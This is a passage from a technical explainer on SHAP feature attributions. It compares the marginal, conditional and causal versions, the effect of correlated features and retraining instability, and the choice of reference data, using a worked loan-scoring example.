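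For the lender, setting income to "low" raises the average score from 42.5 to 49.5. Averaging over only the people with low incomes raises it to 60. The extra 10.5 points come from those people's debt, so on this view an explanation of what income did inside the model should exclude those points.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, where they defined the correct attribution of a feature as its coefficient times its distance from the average. For a linear model, that is the marginal SHAP value, so the marginal version came much closer to the correct attributions than the conditional one. The experiments show that software can estimate the marginal version accurately and that the conditional version is a different quantity, but they don't help decide which version to use.

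In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) extends the causal argument by showing that, with two correlated features, the conditional version averages the attributions from two causal assumptions. Under one, the first feature causes the second and gets the credit for everything they share; under the other, the roles are reversed. In the two-bit example, the attributions are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which average to 0.25 for each feature. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation in both directions at once and is fundamentally unsound.

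This is a good reason not to read conditional attributions as causal effects, but it is a weaker objection to reading them as measures of information. An auditor who asks how much an applicant's postcode reveals about the score is asking about a correlation, and is not claiming that the postcode causes anything.

### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld, who defends it, gives the example of a model that uses age and whether a person has a driving licence, where mixing values from different people can produce a child with a licence. Kumar and colleagues point to features that developers calculate from other features. If the lender stored the product of L and D in a separate column, the marginal version would run the model on applicants with low income, high debt and a 0 in the column that should record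 both. The model could not have learned how to score such applicants from past loans, because none could have that combination.

The two-bit population shows how much this can matter. The four models below give the same output for every case that occurs, but different outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. The attributions are for the case (1, 1).

| Model | Marginal: x₁ | Marginal: x₂ | Conditional: x₁ | Conditional: x₂ |
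|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The marginal attributions in the last row are correct for that formula, which outputs 101 for the input (1, 0). But nobody will submit that input, and attributions of 50.5 and −50 are a strange explanation of a model that in practice outputs only 0 or 1. The conditional version uses only cases that occur, so it gives all four models the same explanation, and readers cannot learn from it which bit the formula uses.

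Frye and colleagues argue that this makes the marginal version easy to manipulate. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but its global marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. The conditional version gave similar explanations for both networks. Frye and colleagues think the zero hides a bias that the other features still carry. But zero could equally be considered the right answer if the question is whether the network uses the sex column.

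Another of their experiments, which is harder to dismiss, used generated data in which 20 features were all noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite bit. A standard outlier detector classified every case correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest values. The marginal version failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds when there was the most. The conditional version failed far less often. The marginal version combined features from cases with different hidden bits, so it created new outliers in the process of explaining real ones. The test favors the conditional version because it judges explanations by how the data arose, but how the data arose is what a user of an outlier detector would want to know.

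Rozenfeld replies that unrealistic inputs are a practical problem, caused by sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, and not a flaw in the theory. This is more convincing for rare combinations than for impossible ones, since more data will never include a child with a driving licence. Minorics and Blöbaum, who had argued for the marginal version with Janzing, later proposed a change to address the problem. Their 2023 paper with Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keeps the idea of setting inputs but restricts the calculation to realistic ones.

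### Choosing by purpose

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because the conditional version requires modeling how all the features are related, while the marginal version requires running the model on kinds of inputs it was not trained on. They take this as a reason to doubt Shapley explanations in general. Chen and colleagues reply that each version answers a legitimate question. The marginal version is "true to the model" and suits their example of a refused loan applicant, while the conditional version is "true to the data" and suits their example of a biologist looking for genes. They ran an experiment for each case.

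The loan experiment used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by their SHAP values under each version. They then set up to ten features to their population averages, starting at the top of the ranking, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

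This result was almost inevitable, because logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's marginal SHAP value. The marginal version therefore ranked features by the same quantity the experiment measured, as Chen and colleagues more or less point out. The result illustrates what the marginal version measures, but it isn't independent evidence that applicants would find it more useful. Real applicants also can't usually set one feature to its average and leave the rest unchanged.

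The gene experiment is a fairer test because the target was separate from both rankings. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group, then ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value. Both versions did better than chance, but the conditional version found more of the 40 causal genes at each position in the ranking, because it could credit a causal gene that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated one.

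Unlike the lasso, an elastic net spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. With an elastic net, the marginal version recovered the causal genes about as well as the conditional version had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even a biologist who wants to learn about the data may not need the conditional version.

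Chen and colleagues' distinction settles many cases, but some purposes don't fit it neatly. A regulator may need the marginal version to check whether the lender's model uses postcode, and the conditional version to check whether its scores vary with postcode through other features.

### Causal Shapley values

Neither version describes what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a value function for this:

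v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Heskes and colleagues use the same notation as Janzing and colleagues for a different intervention. Janzing and colleagues change an entry in the computer, which leaves the other entries unchanged. Heskes and colleagues change the feature in the world, which may change other features before they reach the model, so the result depends on which features cause which. The table shows the refused applicant's attributions if a single causal relationship accounts for the whole correlation between income and debt.

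| Assumed relationship | Low income | High debt | Short job history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income causes high debt | 16.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| High debt causes low income | 6.5 | 18 | 3 |
| Something else, such as illness, causes both | 11 | 13.5 | 3 |

If low income causes debt, imposing a low income on everyone gives 80% of them high debt, so v is 60. Imposing high debt leaves half of them with a low income, so v is 52. Of income's 16.25 points, 11 are then a direct effect, through its own place in the formula, and 5.25 are an indirect effect, through debt. The marginal version includes only direct effects, so it gives the 11 and 13.5 of the last row whatever the causes are. The first two rows match path-dependent TreeSHAP for the trees that tested income first and debt first. That mode in effect treats the order of tests in a tree as a causal order, although the fitting algorithm set the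 order for other reasons.

All three rows fit the same population, so data on applicants cannot show which is right. Heskes and colleagues therefore require the user to supply at least a partial causal order, which places some groups of features before others. For correlated features within a group, the user must also judge whether they influence each other or share a common cause. The software then has to estimate conditional distributions, so the method takes about as much computation as the conditional version.

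Heskes and colleagues applied the method to a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October 2012 with one in December 2012. On each day, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. The marginal version attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal version, which assumed that season affects weather, attributed the predictions to both season and weather, and its explanations for the two days differed. Heskes and colleagues find this closer to how people explain events, but they did not test it with users.

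Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal by Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat, also use a causal order. They average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. If low income causes high debt, income always comes first and gets 17.5 points, which leaves 7 for debt. This method gives up symmetry. Heskes and colleagues show that declaring that one feature precedes another can give one of them all the credit, even if the first has no influence on the second. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent bits is 1. Each bit normally gets 0.25 when the output is 1, but if the user places the first bit before the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.5.

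Researchers are still adding to this family. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric values for genetic data. *RelShap* (2026) builds known dependencies into the value function. If one feature completely determines another, knowing the first fills in the second, but not the reverse. In the paper's linear example, this moves half of the determined feature's marginal credit to the feature that determines it. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) compares several causal variants and notes that the marginal version remains widely used.

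### The dispute in 2026

Researchers disagree about which version is standard. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, write that the marginal version has become dominant in recent work. They note that SHAP's original authors came to favour it for its causal interpretation, and that the most common software uses it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the conditional version "has become standard". Ordinary use supports Whitehouse and colleagues, since a user who runs KernelSHAP gets the marginal version.

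Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops confidence intervals for the conditional version but does not call it the only defensible one. Gnasso holds that the two versions estimate different quantities, one about intervening on the model's inputs and the other about the information that features carry. Chen and colleagues take a similar position, and the two-bit example supports it, because both sides agree on every number in that example and disagree only about whether x₂ should get credit.

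There is little evidence that the choice helps people make better decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight value functions, including marginal and conditional versions, in a study with 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. Across 3,735 case reviews, no version reliably made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation. The conditional version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. The marginal version's 11% increase could be due to chance. The accuracy estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues advise caution with versions that raise confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

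## What correlated features do to attributions

The marginal and conditional versions of SHAP disagree only when features are correlated. The conditional version shifts credit between correlated features, while the marginal version runs the model on combinations of values that were rare or absent in its training data. Retraining the model can also change the attributions, because two equally accurate models can rely on different features from a correlated group.

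### How much credit moves

We can use a model with two features to work out how much credit moves in the conditional version. Let f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with correlation r, and each is standardised (rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Then the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is r·x₁, and the expected value of x₁ given x₂ is r·x₂.

| Known features | Conditional value v |
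|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x₁ | b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁ |
| x₂ | b₂x₂ + r·b₁x₂ |
| Both | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

If x₁ comes first, it adds b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁. If it comes second, it adds the last row minus the third, which is b₁x₁ − r·b₁x₂. The Shapley value is the average of these two amounts:

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

The term b₁x₁ is the marginal SHAP value, and the rest is a transfer between the two features. The attribution to x₁ gains half the expected value of x₂'s term given x₁ and loses half the expected value of x₁'s own term given x₂. The attribution to x₂ changes by the same amount with the opposite sign, so the total does not change.

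A strong correlation doesn't always mean a large transfer. If the two coefficients are equal and the two feature values are equal, the transfer is zero for any r. But a transfer can occur even when the model doesn't use x₂ at all. With b₁ = 10, b₂ = 0, r = 0.6 and both features at 1, x₁ gets 7 points and x₂ gets 3. If x₂ is −1 instead, x₁ gets 13 points and x₂ gets −3, although the output is still 10. A low x₂ usually goes with a low x₁, so in the conditional version a low x₂ lowers the expected output, and x₁ gets 3 extra points to bring the total back to 10.

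Chen and colleagues simulated the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with every feature at 1. If only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives them 2.45 and 2.55 instead of 2 and 3. Near-duplicate features therefore get almost equal credit even if one coefficient is much larger. Chen and colleagues also found that estimates from sampled orders converged more slowly as the correlation rose, and had no sampling error when the features were independent.

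### A column the model never reads

The same thing happens to the lender's features, although they interact and are not normally distributed. Low income raises the refused applicant's expected score from 42.5 to 60 if it comes first, and from 61 to 67 if it comes after high debt. These increases of 17.5 and 6 average 11.75, compared with 11 in the marginal version. For high debt, the increases are 18.5 and 7, which average 12.75, compared with 13.5 in the marginal version.

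Suppose the lender also stores an area code, recorded as 1 or 0, that always equals the low-income flag. The formula does not use it.

| Version | Low income | Area code | High debt | Short job history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, with or without the area code | 11 | 0 | 13.5 | 3 |
| Conditional, without the area code | 11.75 | – | 12.75 | 3 |
| Conditional, with the area code | 6.83 | 6.83 | 10.83 | 3 |

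In the conditional version, the area code provides all the information that the income flag does, so whichever of the two comes first is credited and the other adds nothing. Income comes first in a third of the orders, where it adds 17.5. In a sixth of the orders it comes after debt but before the area code, where it adds 6. Its value is therefore 17.5/3 + 6/6 = 6.83, and the area code's is the same. Debt adds 18.5 in the third of orders where it comes first and 7 in the rest, so its value is 10.83.

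Adding the new column reduces the credit for debt as well as for income. Debt previously had slightly more credit than income, but income and its duplicate now have 13.67 points between them. More duplicates would increase that total and reduce each income column's share. With six income columns, including the original, each would get 2.64 points, less than the 3 for short job history. A lender could therefore move income to the bottom of the list by storing it several times, without changing any scores. This would not work with the marginal version.

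### Scores for people who barely exist

The stronger the correlation, the more the marginal version and permutation importance rely on unrealistic inputs. In the lender's population, 20% of applicants have exactly one of low income and high debt. When debt comes from a random person regardless of income, 50% of composites do. If the correlation between income and debt were 0.96, only 2% of real applicants would have exactly one, but half of the composites still would. A training set of 1,000 loans would then contain about 20 such people, and their scores would determine much of the explanation for everyone else.

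A model's output in such thinly populated regions depends on the type of model. A linear regression extends its straight line, a decision tree returns the value of whichever leaf the input falls into, and a neural network may return almost any value. A model's accuracy on real applicants is very weak evidence about these outputs.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argue in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) that permutation measures mislead for this reason when features depend strongly on one another. They prove that in a linear regression fitted by least squares, a feature's expected permutation importance is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, regardless of its correlation with other features. Dropping the feature and refitting raises the error only by its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. For two standardised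 features with correlation r, shuffling x₁ raises the average squared error by 2b₁², while refitting without it raises the error by b₁²(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.9, the first figure is more than ten times the second.

Correlated features cause fewer problems in a linear model, because the coefficients determine the output everywhere and the permutation score at least reflects the formula correctly. With a flexible model, the score also includes the model's errors in regions where it had no training data. Hooker and colleagues conclude that measuring importance requires at least one more model, such as one refitted without the feature or one of how the features are related.

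More recently, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also calls importance measures based on unrestricted shuffling flawed. One of the team, Cynthia Rudin, helped develop model reliance, the ratio form of permutation importance. The proposed replacements include a conditional form of model reliance and "knockoffs", synthetic features that imitate the correlations of the real ones. The paper reports that its methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Like the conditional version of SHAP, they still need some account of how the features vary together.

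### Estimating which values fit

For the lender's yes-or-no features, we can estimate a conditional distribution by counting applicants. This is harder for continuous features, because hardly anyone shares an applicant's exact income, let alone their exact debt and job history as well. Each subset of known features also needs its own conditional distribution for the rest, and ten features have 1,022 subsets other than the empty and the full one.

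Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended KernelSHAP to correlated features. They warn that assuming independence may give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. They proposed three ways to fill in the missing values:

- The Gaussian approach treats all the features as jointly normal. Once the software has estimated their averages and correlations, a standard formula gives the distribution of any missing features given any known ones.
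- The Gaussian copula approach keeps each feature's own distribution, such as the long upper tail of incomes, and uses the normal distribution only to describe how the features move together.
- The empirical approach takes missing values from real cases and gives more weight to the cases closest to the applicant on the known features.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) report that in simulations their methods outperformed both TreeSHAP and the approach that assumes independence. But the first two of their methods go wrong when the features are related in ways that a normal distribution can't represent, and the third runs short of similar cases as the number of known features grows. In *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021) acknowledge weaknesses in the earlier methods and use vine copulas, which build up the joint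 distribution from many two-feature pieces.

Regression methods avoid modelling the distribution by learning to predict the model's output directly from the known features. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) divides the available methods into these and Monte Carlo methods, which draw the missing values. The package *shapr* (2025) offers many methods of both kinds. It also includes the independence assumption for reference, with a warning that the assumption often gives incorrect conditional values on real data.

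All of this takes computing time, and *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) suggests that this is probably why most software uses the marginal version. For linear models with jointly normal features, Chen and colleagues show that the slow part of the calculation is the same for every applicant. The software can do it once and then explain each applicant's prediction with a few matrix multiplications.

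A poor estimate can make the attributions uninformative, as Sundararajan and Najmi showed with exact matching. If the lender recorded income, debt and time in the job so precisely that no two applicants shared any value, v would jump from 42.5 to 70 with the first known feature and stay there. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so it would get 27.5/3 = 9.17 points regardless of the model's formula. In the diabetes model, adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data made all ten attributions identical.

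The empirical approach accepts near matches instead of exact ones, but someone has to decide how close a case must be to count. A neighbourhood so narrow that it contains only the applicant gives the features equal credit, while one so wide that everyone counts equally gives the marginal version. Choosing LIME's kernel width raises the same difficulty. As with LIME, the user can't directly check the choice, here because nobody knows the true conditional distribution.

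### Equally accurate models, different features

Suppose the lender retrains the model with the area code among the available columns. One training run may produce the original formula, and another may produce the same formula with the area code in place of low income. The two models give every applicant the same score, but for the refused applicant, marginal SHAP gives 11 points to low income under the first model and to the area code under the second.

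How unevenly a model uses correlated features depends on how it learns. A lasso, as in the gene experiment, tends to drop most of the features in a correlated group. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. The feature that the first tree happens to choose absorbs much of the group's shared signal, leaving less for the rest. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) is named after this effect. A random forest grows its trees independently, so its use of interchangeable features evens out as trees are added.

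Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties together. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. And it is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of attributions adding up.)

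The proof assumes that for two features in a correlated group, j and k, training can produce one model in which j is more important and another in which k is. A complete ranking must choose between them, so suppose it puts j above k. If it is stable, it also puts j above k for the second model, but being faithful to that model requires putting k above j. The same argument works if the ranking puts k above j, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

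Nothing in the proof is specific to SHAP, and Caraker and colleagues verified it with the proof-checking language Lean. Its main assumption is that training can produce both models. They show that it can if training is partly random and treats the features alike, and if the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave their joint distribution with the outcome unchanged. Real features rarely meet this strict definition. If they are only similar, whether their order of importance changes between training runs depends on how large the gap in their importances is compared with the variation between runs.

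Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way around the theorem, but it doesn't help if two features have exactly equal effects, because small errors in training would still put one or the other ahead at random. Correlation makes the swaps larger. In a linear regression on two standardised features, the variance of the difference between the two estimated coefficients is proportional to 1/(1 − r), so it is ten times as large at a correlation of 0.9 as at zero.

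Their quantitative predictions for boosting are much less reliable than the theorem. At a correlation of 0.9, a simplified model of the first-mover effect predicts that an ensemble will use the leading feature 5.3 times as often as another feature in its group. In the ensembles they trained, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. For each pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, they compared the two features' mean absolute SHAP values. A pair's flip rate is the share of models in which the two features rank in the less common order, so it can't exceed 50%. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%.

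This is a low bar for calling a dataset unstable, because it is enough for three of the 20 models to reverse the order of a single pair of features anywhere in the ranking. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could swap, which probably explains part of why 93% of datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of those with fewer. According to the paper's introduction, the most important feature changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey didn't measure that. Caraker and colleagues describe 68% as a conservative estimate because 20 models can miss some instability. They give the survey's power to detect instability as 60% in one passage and 32% in another.

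In a closer look at one dataset, they trained 50 models to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. Two measures of size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and had a flip rate of 48%, so ranking them using a single model would reflect little more than the random seed. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of only 2%. Overall, 37% of pairs were unstable. That fell to 23% when all the models were explained on the same test cases, so part of the instability came from changing the cases rather than retraining.

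Records of 32,581 loans from LendingClub served as a control. An applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions as credit history length did. The order of these two features never became unstable, and neither did the order within the other two correlated pairs. Correlation alone is therefore a poor warning sign. The greater concern is features that are both correlated and close together in the ranking.

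Turning off the randomness in training only hides the problem. When XGBoost used every row and column for every tree, all 50 tumour models were identical. But when Caraker and colleagues trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when the randomness came from XGBoost's own sampling. A lender that updates its data every month would see similar changes.

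### What retraining means for one applicant

The theorem is about global rankings, but the same logic applies to a single applicant if two models rank that person's features in opposite orders, as they did with income and the area code. Caraker and colleagues also argue that explanations of single cases are on average at least as unstable as global rankings, because averaging over many cases smooths out noise.

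That argument assumes the gap in importance between two features is the same for an individual as it is on average, which is often false. Suppose each training run produces a model close to x₁ + x₂, with coefficients that vary slightly around 1. The two features have almost the same global importance, so which one ranks first is essentially random from run to run. But for an applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.1, the marginal attributions are about 2 and 0.1 in every run. A person whose values on two correlated features differ clearly can therefore have a stable explanation even when the global ranking is unstable.

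Strong correlation makes such people rare, though, and a simulation by Caraker and colleagues suggests how much instability may remain. They generated 10,000 loan applications with five forms of income, including salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model produced the explanation. The features were designed to be similar, so this isn't an estimate for real lenders, but it shows that the instability can affect the reasons given in the letters applicants receive.

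Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, prove that if two models' outputs differ by at most some amount on realistic cases, their conditional attributions differ by at most twice that amount. If retraining changed no possible applicant's score by more than 1 point, it could change a conditional attribution by at most 2 points. Marginal attributions have no such limit. The income model and the area-code model give identical scores to everyone, but their marginal attributions differ by 11 points. Their conditional attributions are the same, at 6.83 for each feature.

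The bound requires the true conditional distribution and is useful only if the models agree closely on every case, which equal average accuracy doesn't guarantee. Caraker and colleagues prove that their theorem also covers conditional attributions when two features have equal effects and the same causal position. But if the models agree closely, the bound implies that only features with nearly equal attributions can swap.

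Their experiments don't establish how much the conditional version helps in practice. They used the SHAP software's interventional mode, which computes the marginal version, as a stand-in for the conditional one, and acknowledge that this isn't an exact test. Two of the experiments also conflict. At a correlation of 0.9, with coefficients that differed by 0.2, the flip rate was 48% in one and zero in the other.

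Attributions can depend on the type of model as well as on the training run. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP attributions can disagree between models of different types that make the same predictions. A lender who replaced a regression with a tree ensemble might therefore give applicants different reasons for the same decisions.

An attribution can still be right for the model that produced it. If the lender's current model uses income and not the area code, income is the right answer for an applicant who asks why that model's prediction led to a refusal. But because retraining can change which of the two the model uses, the applicant can't infer that lenders care about income, or that next month's model will still use it.

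### Intervals, averages and groups

One response is to attach a confidence interval to each importance value and decline to rank features whose intervals overlap. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that this reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.1%. It did so by leaving almost half the pairs unranked, which may be the honest result. But an interval covers only the kind of variation that went into it. When they repeatedly resampled the data used to explain a single model, the flip rate stayed at 18.8%, because resampling reveals nothing about what another training run would have produced. (Variation between runs of SHAP on one fixed model is a separate matter.)

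Gnasso notes that existing packages offer no intervals with established coverage for the conditional version. In simulations with 500 cases, Gnasso's 95% intervals for global importance contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. However, the five features in those simulations were independent, and the assumed form of their joint distribution was correct. If the assumed form is wrong, the interval settles around the wrong value, and Gnasso gives a limit on the size of that error. The intervals also don't apply to a single applicant's attribution.

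Another response is to average importance over many models. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different seeds and averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them, a method they call DASH. In the same simulated data, DASH reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7% while still ranking every pair of features. They estimate that starting with five models and adding more only for doubtful pairs would take about 12 models on average.

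For very similar features, 25 models may be far too few. The flip rate for worst perimeter and worst area was 30% after averaging 25 models, and the researchers' formula implies that reducing it to 5% would take about 120. They report that it reached zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so only one average was possible. If two features are interchangeable, any finite average will put one slightly ahead at random. The method therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie, and the researchers use a significance test on the difference.

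Averaging over 25 models also changes what the attributions describe, from one model's behavior to what the training procedure tends to produce. This suits a scientist looking for predictors that will replicate, but a refused applicant was scored by only one of those models. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could use the average to name income and debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons for a refusal. If the deployed model relied on only one of them, the refusal letter would name a factor that played no part in the decision, which would conflict with the US requirement to give reasons based on factors the lender actually scored. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

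Grouping correlated features works better for single cases. Aas and colleagues proposed adding up the individual Shapley values within each group. *groupShapley* (2021) instead treats each group as one player, which can give a different result. In the conditional version, the separate values for income and the area code add up to 13.67. Treated as one player, they get 11.75, the same value income had before the area code was added. Adding further duplicates to the group would not change it.

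Treating groups as players helps with the other problems too. The software fills in income and the area code together, so it never creates an applicant whose income doesn't fit the area code. In the marginal version, the group gets 11 points whichever of the two columns the model uses. If the lender adds debt to the group, the group gets 24.5 points and job history gets 3 in both the marginal and the conditional version, because the two groups are independent. The calculation is also smaller, since the number of subsets depends on the number of groups rather than the number of features.

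Least squares shows why the total attribution for a group of features can be stable when the individual attributions aren't. With two standardised features at a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the estimated coefficients has 19 times the variance of the sum of the coefficients. The data therefore give a much more precise estimate of the features' combined effect than of how it divides between them.

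Grouping hides how much each feature contributed. An applicant who learns that "income and debt" added 24.5 points doesn't know which to work on, although the formula treats them differently. Someone also has to decide which features to group. Caraker and colleagues group features with correlations above 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.7 would leave the lender's income and debt, at 0.6, with separate attributions. Grouping is easiest to defend for columns that record nearly the same thing, such as income and its area code. For features that an applicant could change separately, a lender can report the group's total together with the individual values and say how much those values depend on the version of SHAP and on the training run.

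## How the choice of reference data changes the answer

Attributions depend on the reference case or background data used for comparison, a choice Sarpong and Commey sum up as the question "Compared to what?" Attributions can therefore change even when the model, the applicant and the version of SHAP stay the same.

### One applicant, three comparisons

The refused applicant scores 70. The table uses the marginal version of SHAP to compare that score with three different references.

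| Reference | Question | Low income | High debt | Short job history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with none of the three marks | Why is the score 50 points above that of someone with a clean record? | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| A person with high debt only | Why is the score 35 points above that of someone who also has high debt? | 30 | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| The whole population | Why is the score 27.5 points above average? | 11 | 13.5 | 3 | 27.5 |

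High debt has the largest contribution in the first and third rows and a contribution of zero in the second, and all three rows are correct. In the second row, the applicant and the reference person both have high debt, so switching that feature from one to the other never changes the score. The same is true of any feature whose value matches the reference. The zero means that high debt can't explain a difference between two people who both have it. The model still uses debt, since the applicant would score 35 instead of 70 without high debt. Income's contribution is 30 points instead of 20 because high debt is present from the start, so switching income always adds the whole interaction between the two features.

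The third row is an average of many comparisons with one person each, and writing them out shows where 11 and 13.5 come from.

| Reference person's income and debt | Share of population | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither low income nor high debt | 40% | 20 | 25 |
| Low income only | 10% | 0 | 35 |
| High debt only | 10% | 30 | 0 |
| Low income and high debt | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | | **11** | **13.5** |

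The 11 points for income are an average over the population, and no single reference person would produce that number. Half the population also has a low income, so the applicant's low income contributes nothing in a comparison with any of them, but it contributes 20 or 30 points in a comparison with someone from the other half.

### The usual references

Many programs that use gradients set every reference value to zero, which is simple and repeatable. For the lender, this describes a sensible reference person because the data use 0 to mean that a mark is absent. If the income column instead recorded 1 for a good income, an all-zero reference would be a person with a low income, and the applicant's attributions would be 0, 35 and 5. If the column recorded income in dollars, the reference would be a person with no income.

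Sundararajan and Najmi consider it desirable that a feature's attribution not depend on its units or zero point, and give temperature as an example. Their reference-case version of the Shapley value has this property if the user converts the reference along with everything else. A program that always uses zero as the reference skips this conversion, so it compares today's temperature with 0°C if the data are in Celsius and with about −18°C if they are in Fahrenheit.

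In images, zero usually means black, so the black parts of a photograph match the reference and get no credit, even if the classifier recognises the object by its dark outline. Sarpong and Commey list blurred images and paraphrased sentences as alternatives suited to particular kinds of data. Text has no natural zero, and any replacement word has its own meaning. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) describes a film review classifier that gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gave "practice is fun but brief" 51%. If "practice" replaces "plot" to represent its absence, much of the measured difference comes from "practice" itself. Lu proposes choosing replacements that give the model no information about the label, though a word that is neutral alone may not be neutral in a sentence.

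The population mean seems less arbitrary than zero, and it needs only one reference case. For the lender, that case has values of 0.5 for low income, 0.5 for high debt and 0.4 for short job history, which no real person has. The formula gives it a score of 39.5, while the average score across people is 42.5. The two differ because of the interaction in the formula. With this reference, the refused applicant's attributions are 12.5, 15 and 3.

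The attributions could also be quite different with another model that gives every real applicant the same score as the first. Suppose a decision tree splits each feature at 0.5 and sends values of 0.5 or less down the lower branch. It treats the average person as having no marks and returns 20, so the attributions are 20, 25 and 5. Using the average as the reference requires running the model on an input the lender never meant it to score.

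Using a real, typical person as the reference avoids fractional values and gives the customer a comparison they can picture. But there may be several typical people. The two most common profiles among the lender's applicants each make up 24% of the total. One has no marks, and the other has low income and high debt but a long job history. The applicant's attributions are 20, 25 and 5 compared with the first profile, but 0, 0 and 5 compared with the second, which leaves a short job history as the only reason for the higher score. Even with a realistic reference, the method can create unrealistic inputs, because it still mixes the reference's values with the applicant's.

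Using the whole population as the reference removes the need to choose one person and shows what is unusual about the applicant. It suits a developer who wants to explain many cases against the same reference. But the average applicant may not be someone who gets a loan. If a recession left every applicant with a low income and high debt, the refused applicant's score would still be 70, but the attributions would fall to 0, 0 and 3. Low income and high debt would have attributions of zero, even though they added most of the points, because every applicant had them.

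A refused applicant may care more about how they differ from people who were accepted. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 50. This excludes the 40% of applicants with both low income and high debt, and the rest have an average score of 26.2. Using the accepted applicants as background data gives the refused applicant 18.3 points for income, 22.5 for debt and 3 for job history. These points account for the gap between the applicant's score and the accepted average, which is larger than the gap to the cutoff. Two-thirds of the accepted applicants have neither low income nor high debt, so they scored well below the cutoff. The background data would also change if the lender moved the cutoff.

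### Comparison groups in US credit rules

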